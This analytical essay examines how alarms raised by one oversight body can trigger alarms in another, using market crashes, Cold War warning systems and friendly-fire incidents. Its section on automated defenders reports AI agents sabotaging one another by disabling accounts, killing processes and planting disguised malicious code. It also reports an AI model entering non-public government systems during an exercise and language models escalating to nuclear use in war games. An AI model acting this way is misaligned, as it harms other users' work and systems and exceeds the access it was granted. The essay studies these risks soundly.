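### What the model leaves out

In real organisations, the growth in alerts stops once analysts have more than they can read, since unread alerts prompt no action. This is a poor safeguard, because a report of a real attack may also go unread.

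People also learn, which can raise or lower the gain. An analyst who has twice traced an alarm to the same agency will probably phone that agency before reporting a third. But an organisation that believes it is under attack often tells its staff to report anything unusual. The figures in the matrix then rise during the chain, and a loop gain that began at 0.6 may rise with them.

The basic model also leaves out calming messages. In the Hawkes process that *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* describes, one event can make another more likely or have no effect on it, but it can never make it less likely. When a developer announces that the traffic comes from its own test, others raise fewer alerts, so the model overstates the risk of escalation among bodies that talk to each other.

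The simple test understates the risk from bodies that look for agreement between reports. Its model adds up the effects of separate alerts, whereas an agency that shelves one report but acts on two is responding to the combination. *Multivariate Quadratic Hawkes Processes* (2022) studies systems in which pairs of events have an extra effect. If the largest eigenvalue for single events is above 1, the process explodes as before. If it is below 1 but the combined effects exceed a second critical value, the process continues indefinitely with an infinite average rate, because some bursts are so large that the long-run average never settles. This second result is a conjecture based on simulations, but it suggests that a group of bodies could pass the simple test and still be prone to rare, enormous bursts of alarm.

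All the figures here are invented, because nobody has published a trigger matrix for AI oversight bodies. To estimate one, the bodies would have to pool their alerts with exact times, which is roughly what financial regulators did after the flash crash of May 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US trading in shares and futures, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after that day's crash. Prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2.30 pm the fall accelerated, and within minutes the market dropped more than 5% further before recovering almost as fast. About 14% of securities fell much more than the rest, and some traded at one cent.

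Many US exchanges trade the same shares at the same time, and in 2010 each had its own safeguards. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange temporarily slowed trading in it so that more buyers could arrive. Traders in a hurry could send their orders to other exchanges, where there might be few buyers. A second safeguard, called self-help, allowed an exchange to stop sending orders to another that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. In the minutes before 2.40 pm, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main market for exchange-traded funds. Either safeguard could have protected one exchange's customers while cutting everyone else off from willing buyers. Falling prices could then trigger stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a given level, and those sales could push prices down further.

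CFTC and SEC staff offered this only as a hypothesis, though it would be a clear example of cross-triggering if true. They also recorded the opposite view, that slow trading had attracted buyers and softened the fall. Their final report in September did not find that either safeguard had been a main cause.

It put more weight on a different feedback loop. A fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, and its own sales helped push the volume up further.

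The final report also identified safeguards as a cause, though mostly those of trading firms. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that someone could check what was happening. This is prudent for a single firm, but on 6 May many did it at once, and the remaining sell orders executed against stub quotes, the token bids of a cent or so that market makers post when they don't intend to trade. The crash is good evidence that sensible precautions can do damage together, but weaker evidence that they trigger each other, because many of the firms were reacting to the same fall in prices, as two monitors with a shared weakness react to the same backup.

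One safeguard seems to have worked well. Software at the Chicago futures exchange checked whether the latest price would set off a cascade of stop-loss orders and push the price beyond a fixed range. At 2:45:28 pm it detected that this was about to happen and stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose. The software had in effect estimated the next round of the loop and interrupted it. But the pause covered only futures, and over the next ten minutes sellers of individual shares were still selling at stub quotes on the stock exchanges.

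### Coordinated halts and 24 August 2015

Within weeks the SEC and the exchanges agreed on a common rule. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every market, so nobody could route an order around the pause. From 2013 a refined version called limit up-limit down replaced this rule. It keeps trades within a band around the recent average price and halts a security on every market if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

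The new system was first severely tested on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls around the world. Safeguards against a disorderly opening delayed the start of trading in New York for nearly half of the shares that exchange-traded funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that itself trades like a share. Traders keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do this safely when half the basket has no price. Fund prices plunged, which set off 1,278 trading halts. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

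Here one safeguard does appear to have triggered another. The delayed openings, meant to calm the market, helped cause the price falls that the halts were meant to stop. But they can't be the whole explanation, because InvestmentNews noted that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, and late openings in New York do little to explain trouble in a fund of Nasdaq shares.

The halts also slowed the recovery. The price bands were twice as wide at the opening as later in the morning, so a fund could fall in big steps but then had to climb back in small ones. The exchange that listed most of the funds also limited the price at which a halted fund could reopen, which slowed the recovery further. In their research on that day's events, SEC staff also considered the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a summary by the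 law firm Katten.

So the reform had done what regulators designed it to do, which was to make all exchanges stop trading a given fund at the same moment. But the system treated each security separately, ignoring the link between a fund and the shares it holds, and it coordinated the start of a halt better than the end. Later amendments dealt mainly with how halts ended. According to documents held by the SEC, one amendment used the previous day's closing price on the main exchange as the starting price for the bands when no opening auction had taken place. Another, approved in January 2017, made the other exchanges wait until a security's main exchange had reopened it. A coordinated pause among AI oversight bodies would likewise need a list of the systems that depend on one another and an agreement on who may restart them.

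### When automated defenders meet

Security software already blocks addresses, isolates machines and scans suspicious systems without waiting for a person. Each of these actions can look hostile from the other end. Many attacks begin with a scan, and a company whose traffic suddenly stops getting through may suspect an attack meant to knock it offline. If two tools each scan any address that scans them, one stray probe would set them scanning each other forever. If each tool sent three probes for every one it received, the number of probes would grow ninefold with each round trip until some limit on repeated responses stopped it.

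Human approval lowers the loop gain. Suppose that, with fully automatic responses, each alert at A would cause 1.5 alerts at B, and each alert at B would cause 1.25 at A, but staff on both sides approve only 40% of the responses. That gives the original figures of 0.6 and 0.5, with a loop gain of 0.3. If both bodies drop the approval step to save time, the gain rises to 1.875. If only one drops it, the gain is 0.75 and the alerts still die out. A single human check can be enough to stabilise a loop between two bodies, provided that the person isn't approving everything out of habit.

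Documented cases show parts of this process. Other antivirus companies' products adopted Kaspersky's false verdicts within ten days, and general security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute detected the institute's own test. The responses did not set off the first party again in either case.

A complete loop appeared in an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared machine, and none of them knew about the others. The agents soon found their work disappearing. With every model tested, they quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.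 One agent considered revoking the others' access and correctly described the step as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, typically after the agents realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Some apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. But greater ability did not guarantee restraint. In some runs, the Mythos models locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

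The coding agents in this experiment had goals that could not all be met, whereas the defenders of two companies usually want compatible things, which should make a truce between them easier. But the agents could leave each other messages on a shared machine, and security tools in separate organisations generally have no such channel. The experiment is best read as evidence about how readily agents mistake interference for hostility, and it offers little basis for estimating how often security tools will do so.

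Loops can also form without any suspicion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. *Agents of Chaos*, which presents eleven case studies of AI agents, lists action loops and uncontrolled resource use among their failures. One agent disabled its email program entirely because it had no tool for deleting a confidential message.

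Collisions between automated defenders at work are so far a forecast. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’*, Alspach (2026) reported a warning from James Robinson, the security chief of Netskope, who imagines an employee reporting a suspicious email and six agents responding at once, each contacting the same people for evidence. The article describes no case of this happening, but it includes testimony that human analysts already sometimes work on the same incident without realising it, though more slowly than agents would.

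Robinson suggests borrowing from early Ethernet, in which computers shared a single cable. Each computer checked that the cable was free before sending, and if two sent at once, both stopped and waited for a random time before trying again. A security agent could check whether another had already claimed an incident. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that companies already settle such overlaps among people through a central system that decides whose actions take priority. Both remedies need a shared channel or a common superior. Six agents inside one company have these, but an intelligence service, a developer and the company that the developer's agent has attacked usually don't.

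Developers do little testing that would show how large the problem is. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the reports developers publish with new models contain almost no evaluations of several agents interacting, and tests of a single agent can't reveal how a group will develop. Testing a security tool alone has the same limitation. Its maker can measure how often it raises a false alarm, but the loop gain depends on whatever reacts to the tool.

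## Rival states whose warning systems watch each other

The companies and agencies in the earlier examples would have been glad to learn that an alert was false, and any of them could have phoned another to ask. Rival states cannot ask so freely. A government that asks why the other side's bombers have moved reveals that it can see them. It also cannot trust the answer, because a state preparing a surprise attack would claim to be holding an exercise, just as an innocent one would.

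A state that fears an attack takes the same precautions as one that plans to attack and expects retaliation. Both send submarines to sea, disperse aircraft and move leaders to shelters. Each side therefore treats the other's precautions as evidence of an attack and takes precautions of its own. The loop gain can exceed 1, meaning that each alert leads to more than one new alert on average, so alerts keep multiplying even if both governments want peace.

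Tension also makes false alarms more convincing. In the first example, where 1 event in 10,000 was a threat, an alert had a 0.9% chance of being right. If a crisis leads commanders to think an attack has a 1 in 100 chance before any alert arrives, an alert from the same monitor raises their estimate to about 48%.

### The theory of linked alerts

Paul Bracken, an American political scientist, described this danger in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). Both superpowers had closely connected their satellites, radars and listening posts to the commands that controlled their weapons, so each could detect the other's alert almost at once. Commanders might not know what the alert meant, but the possible consequences were so serious that they had to take protective measures, which the other side's sensors then detected. Bracken expected such an exchange to spread from ships to aircraft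 and missiles, because the same warning reached all of them. He compared it with the summer of 1914, when each army's mobilisation gave its neighbours a reason to mobilise.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, explained in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) why such a process might end in a launch. Headquarters and communications were much easier to destroy than the weapons they controlled, so a leader who waited for the first explosions might lose the ability to retaliate. Both militaries therefore prepared to launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in flight. That left leaders a few minutes to judge whether the warning was real.

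The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for evidence in American military records, and one of the best examples in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also sounded at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

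Two days later, an American U-2 aircraft collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters were carrying nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

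Sagan's cases show that an alert can make an unrelated accident much more dangerous, and that a safeguard at one base can set off weapons at another. They are weaker evidence for the upward spiral that Bracken feared, because each chain stopped after a few steps. The United States also raised its alert level worldwide in October 1973, and that crisis ended without war. But a handful of crises can't rule out such a spiral, because the unstable loop in the earlier example had a better than 40% chance of getting through ten incidents without trouble.

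### RYAN and Able Archer 83

Historians have argued most about a case from 1983. RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", was a programme in which the KGB and allied intelligence services looked for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. Senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941 and did not intend to be surprised again. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation that obtains and publishes secret government records, found a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, warned of a real risk of war. He became the Soviet leader in November 1982.

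In *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), the historian Simon Miles reconstructed the programme from the archives of former Soviet allies. The heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services met in May 1982 to agree on how to cooperate on early warning. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of signs to look for. Over the years, the services considered signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their treasures to safety.

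Almost all of these things also happen in peacetime, and a long list makes false alarms nearly certain. The final list, which the services did not agree on until 1986, had 292 items. If each item independently had a 1% chance of appearing on a given day for a harmless reason, at least one would appear on about 95% of days.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said the programme required posts abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters thus received the information without the doubts of the people who had collected it. According to a later American review, the reports made Soviet leaders more anxious, which led to demands for more reports. In such a cycle, headquarters treats the reports it demanded as evidence that it was right to demand them.

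By autumn 1983 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in western Europe. Able Archer 83, the last of NATO's annual autumn exercises that year, ran from 7 to 11 November and rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes and, when those failed, heavier ones. The after-action report quoted in Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013) dates the approval of the heavier strikes to the afternoon of 10 November and their simulated launch to the next morning.

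The Soviet Union had reason to be wary of exercises, because it had used one as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. American officials knew that Soviet leaders were nervous. The National Security Council kept President Ronald Reagan, the vice president and the most senior commanders out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow still sent a telegram, on 8 or 9 November, reporting an alert at American bases and raising the possibility that the countdown to a nuclear strike had begun.

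Soviet air bases in East Germany and Poland did become more active, and some missile units raised their alert level. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw this and was alarmed. Bracken's theory predicts that the Americans would have raised the readiness of their forces too, but Perroots gave instructions not to, and the exercise ended on schedule. He later came to believe that the two sides had narrowly avoided war.

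### How frightened was Moscow?

In 1984 US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. Perroots protested when he retired in 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the case. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the board's report after a 12-year fight and took it as proof that the war scare was real. Nate Jones, who worked there, argued in 2013 that the Kremlin genuinely feared war and that this fear had greatly increased the risk of war through miscalculation. The board was more careful about the exercise. It wrote that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

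Miles thinks even this goes too far. He found that in the autumn of 1983 RYAN was still a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

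Warsaw Pact observers also understood that they were watching an exercise. NATO held a similar one every year, and an East German report described the 1983 script in advance, including its five days of limited nuclear use. Rainer Rupp, a spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the radio circuits that NATO would use for a nuclear order and believed they would recognise a real one.

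The timing fits too, because the Warsaw Pact's alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise's script reached the use of nuclear weapons and the exercise could best have hidden a real attack. When the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, next met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in an archive. Miles follows the historian Mark Kramer in suspecting that Gordievsky misinterpreted reports of unfounded rumours.

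Miles has the stronger case about what Soviet leaders thought, because Jones and the board relied almost entirely on Western documents and on Gordievsky. His case isn't conclusive, since most KGB files remain closed and retired officials may prefer to remember themselves as calm. Politburo minutes also can't show what an air base commander feared. The evidence supports the view that a NATO exercise prompted a limited Soviet alert, an American officer noticed it and the reaction went no further. It doesn't support the popular story that Moscow nearly launched its missiles.

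If Miles is right, spying made the situation safer. Rupp and the radio intercepts gave the Warsaw Pact independent evidence to check against outward signs such as car parks and blood drives. A state that loses such sources has to rely on the outward signs, which are easier to misread.

### Deterrence by threatening AI projects

One proposal would make such signs central to AI policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system far more capable than people, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage such projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks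 and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

Such deterrence requires an intelligence service to recognise a threatening project before it succeeds. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre and its power supply, and trade records may show who is buying chips. Intercepted messages or a well-placed spy might reveal what the chips are for. But a company preparing an ordinary commercial model also builds data centres, buys chips and hires researchers. Unlike a missile launch, which is visible from space, a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one when it starts.

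Better security is especially hard for a rival to interpret. Suppose a developer has lost secrets to criminals and responds by isolating its network, vetting its staff and moving important work underground. A rival could take the same steps as a sign that the developer has started a decisive project and wants to hide it. The steps also keep the rival's spies from seeing the work and make sabotage harder, so the rival may conclude that it has to act now or lose the chance. If the rival spies more aggressively and the developer detects it, the developer has a reason to tighten its security again.

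*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The essay also credits mutual deterrence with slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

Sabotage would cause another problem that nuclear deterrence largely lacks. Covert sabotage is meant to look like bad luck, so a state that expects it may suspect an attack whenever a software error makes a training run fail. A test that gets out of control could also look like an attack. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is a close ally of the United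 States, but if the model had entered a Chinese AI laboratory's network, Chinese officials might reasonably have taken this for the first step of a sabotage campaign.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on other countries' laboratories, much as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction without recommending nuclear war. In their view, states can already attack AI projects, and the remaining task is to make the resulting standoff stable. They suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

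These measures would reduce the harm from an attack and make some misunderstandings less likely. Inspection would help most, because it would replace guesses about what goes on inside a building with evidence. It would also be the hardest to agree on, since an inspector who can confirm that a project is harmless can probably learn how to copy or sabotage it. So the reply deals well with the charge of advocating attacks, but states could still misread a rival's precautions.

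### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states to see whether they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential experiment. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

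All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. A few simulations ended in nuclear attacks. The models are now several generations out of date, so the experiment's escalation rates are weak evidence of how current systems would behave.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public statement of intent and a secret action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

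No model ever gave way or withdrew; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides had a record of doing what they said. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines strongly affected which models won. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Payne reports that one model, apparently passive when it had plenty of time, became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

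The game was set up to produce rivals, since it had winners and losers and a leader who gave way would have lost. No human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. Payne warns that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

Neither experiment tested monitors. The models played heads of state facing a known adversary, whereas a monitor has to determine whether an event is a threat. The experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate hit rates, false alarm rates or loop gain. Payne's game came close to unintended escalation in one respect, because the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told the change was an accident. A similar experiment could give two models ambiguous sensor data instead of an opponent's moves and count how often one model's precautions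 trigger a response from the other.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could translate a message and think before replying, and operators tested it every hour.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship and were not joining the war. This was deconfliction, the exchange of information about current activity to keep two sides' operations from colliding. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the hotline to threaten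 military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson sent the US Mediterranean fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

Nobody can know how either crisis would have gone without the hotline. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers and the caller knows what happened. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. OpenAI had to investigate before it could say that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so a government calling a rival in the first hours might have had nothing useful to report.

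Navies needed a more routine arrangement because their ships met so often. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, practised attacks on each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 let the navies keep watching each other but required their ships to keep a safe distance and announce manoeuvres with agreed signals. It also banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies gave notice of dangerous exercises, reported collisions to each other through their attachés and met every year to review incidents.

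In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The meetings had continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, perhaps because naval officers could discuss a near miss without negotiating about anything else. The agreement may not have caused the decline, since relations were also improving when it began and both navies had learned from experience. It also did not prevent deliberate confrontations such as the one in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

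### An AI incident line that is still mostly a plan

States have agreed on part of a hotline for AI incidents, but they have no public equivalent of the rules at sea for AI. In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Within days, after a summit between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to create a channel for such incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

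Nearly two months later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Staff who first use the channel in an emergency will also have no experience of how the other side reports a mistake. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency, which the annual naval meetings provided.

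On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule could stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but it would not stop companies' automated defences from probing each other's networks, because it concerns military decisions. Officials could also still approve a strike because two monitors had reported an attack that never took place.

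## What studies of friendly fire show about mistaken identity

Friendly fire, an attack on one's own side or an ally, is the closest well-documented parallel to mistakes among AI oversight bodies. Rival governments often can't ask each other what a suspicious movement means, but forces on the same side can, and they still sometimes shoot at each other despite having every reason to answer truthfully. Investigators can usually interview the people involved, replay the radio traffic and compare what everyone did with what the rules required.

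Five steps lead to a shot. A sensor detects an object. Operators track it by recognising each new reading as the same object. They identify it as friendly, hostile or neutral. A commander then authorises force, and a crew or a machine fires at it. An AI oversight body goes through similar steps when it notices odd traffic, links it to other activity, decides whose it is, gets permission to respond and cuts the traffic off.

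### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, was there to tell the fighters who else was flying.

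The AWACS had lost sight of the helicopters after they flew into mountain valleys. When the lead pilot's radar detected them from about 40 miles away, a controller told him that he saw nothing there. The fighters reported the contact again from 20 miles, and this time the controller could see it too. The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that friendly identification signals were by then appearing intermittently on several of the AWACS crew's screens, but nobody on board warned the pilots.

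Three checks then failed to identify the helicopters. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded radio signal and shows any correct reply. The helicopter crews were using the code for flights outside the zone because they didn't know a different code applied inside it. A separate, encrypted mode showed the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing.

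The day's flight orders should have been another safeguard. But The National Interest's *Tragedy* recounts that they contained no details of the helicopters' flight, so the controller passed none on, and the fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area. The pilots had to identify the helicopters by sight. The leader flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used, and said so over the radio. The wingman answered that he saw two. The leader took this as agreement, but the wingman later told investigators he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

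An Air Force board investigated the attack, and GAO, which audits for Congress, reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). GAO found that the board had concentrated on command and control problems, including people's ignorance of procedures. It criticised the board for not discussing a rule that required the pilots to report an unknown aircraft to a senior officer on the AWACS, who had the authority to stop the attack. GAO told Congress in 1998 that the Air Force had court-martialled one officer, who was acquitted, and had sent letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling to ten others.

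In *Friendly Fire*, Snook, an army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, tried to explain a disaster for which two years of investigation had found no culprit. His main idea is practical drift, in which what people do gradually departs from what written procedures require. Planners write rules for a whole organisation, and each unit then adapts them to its own work, usually for good reasons. Nothing goes wrong while the units rarely depend on one another, but each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. When two units suddenly have to depend on each other, both act on assumptions that are long out of date.

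In Iraq, the written rules required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered. Army helicopters routinely went in earlier because their work required it, and the people who dealt with them daily considered this normal. The fighter pilots had been told to expect an empty sky and did not know about the exception.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treated the shootdown as a failure of control at every level of the organisation. One of their main concerns was overlapping authority. On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft travelling to the zone and another handled those inside it. The helicopters should have switched to the second controller at the boundary but stayed on the first one's frequency, while the fighters were talking to the second. Neither controller had all the information, and each could reasonably assume that the other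 was dealing with the problem. At a higher level, the army and air force planned their flights largely separately, so no single planner was likely to notice the conflict.

An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the case, according to lemonodor's *Dysfunction* (2003), a blog post about this analysis. The count is hard to interpret because nobody counted the mistakes on days when the same operation ran without an accident. Snook's theory does predict that many such mistakes would build up unnoticed for years, but it is less useful for deciding which to fix first.

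### Patriot missiles in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, the crews of Patriot batteries had much less time than the F-15 pilots, and software did most of the identification. Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

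Cross-triggering in its simplest form occurred between these two events, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's warning equipment indicated a hostile missile site, so he fired at the radar and damaged it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. Its task force judged that Patriot had performed well against ballistic missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it protected. But the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had worked very badly, a problem already seen in training exercises. Batteries also had no reliable way to combine their tracks with those of other radars and aircraft, so a crew could fire at something that another unit knew was friendly.

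The third problem was how the crews used the system. Patriot worked largely automatically, and instructors had taught operators to trust it, which suited a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in this war, nine missiles arrived amid about 41,000 allied flights. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Because real targets were so rare, those two errors made up 18% of the 11 engagements. The task force recommended giving operators more control and changing the displays, software and training to support it.

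### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both aircraft for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had attacked the ships that night. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out.

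The problems began before the night of the shootdown. Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier's group of ships but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen that came before the Houthi attack. Air Force Times reported that the air defence plan for the night went out without full approval and did not reach every unit. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some strike jets to air defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

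The equipment for tracking friendly aircraft was also failing. Ships and jets share their positions automatically over a radio network called Link 16, which was down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. Early in the deployment, the Navy had noticed "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units, Business Insider reported. Shortly before the shooting, the crew had to reduce radar coverage so that the ship's helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Some messages from the returning aircraft went unanswered. People on Gettysburg believed all the friendly jets had landed.

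The IFF system could have corrected that belief, but it had been failing intermittently throughout the deployment. Operators who didn't know about the fault had just come on shift, according to The Washington Times (2025). They marked the two jets as "unknown".

A hypothetical example shows why it mattered that they didn't know. Suppose that of every 1,000 objects approaching the ship, 100 are enemy missiles, which never reply to IFF, and 900 are friendly aircraft. If the system misses 1% of friendly replies, 9 friendly aircraft will seem silent, and 100 of the 109 silent objects, or 92%, will be missiles. If it misses 30%, 270 friendly aircraft will seem silent, and only 27% of silent objects will be missiles. An operator who believes a faulty system is working will therefore be far too confident that a silent object is a missile.

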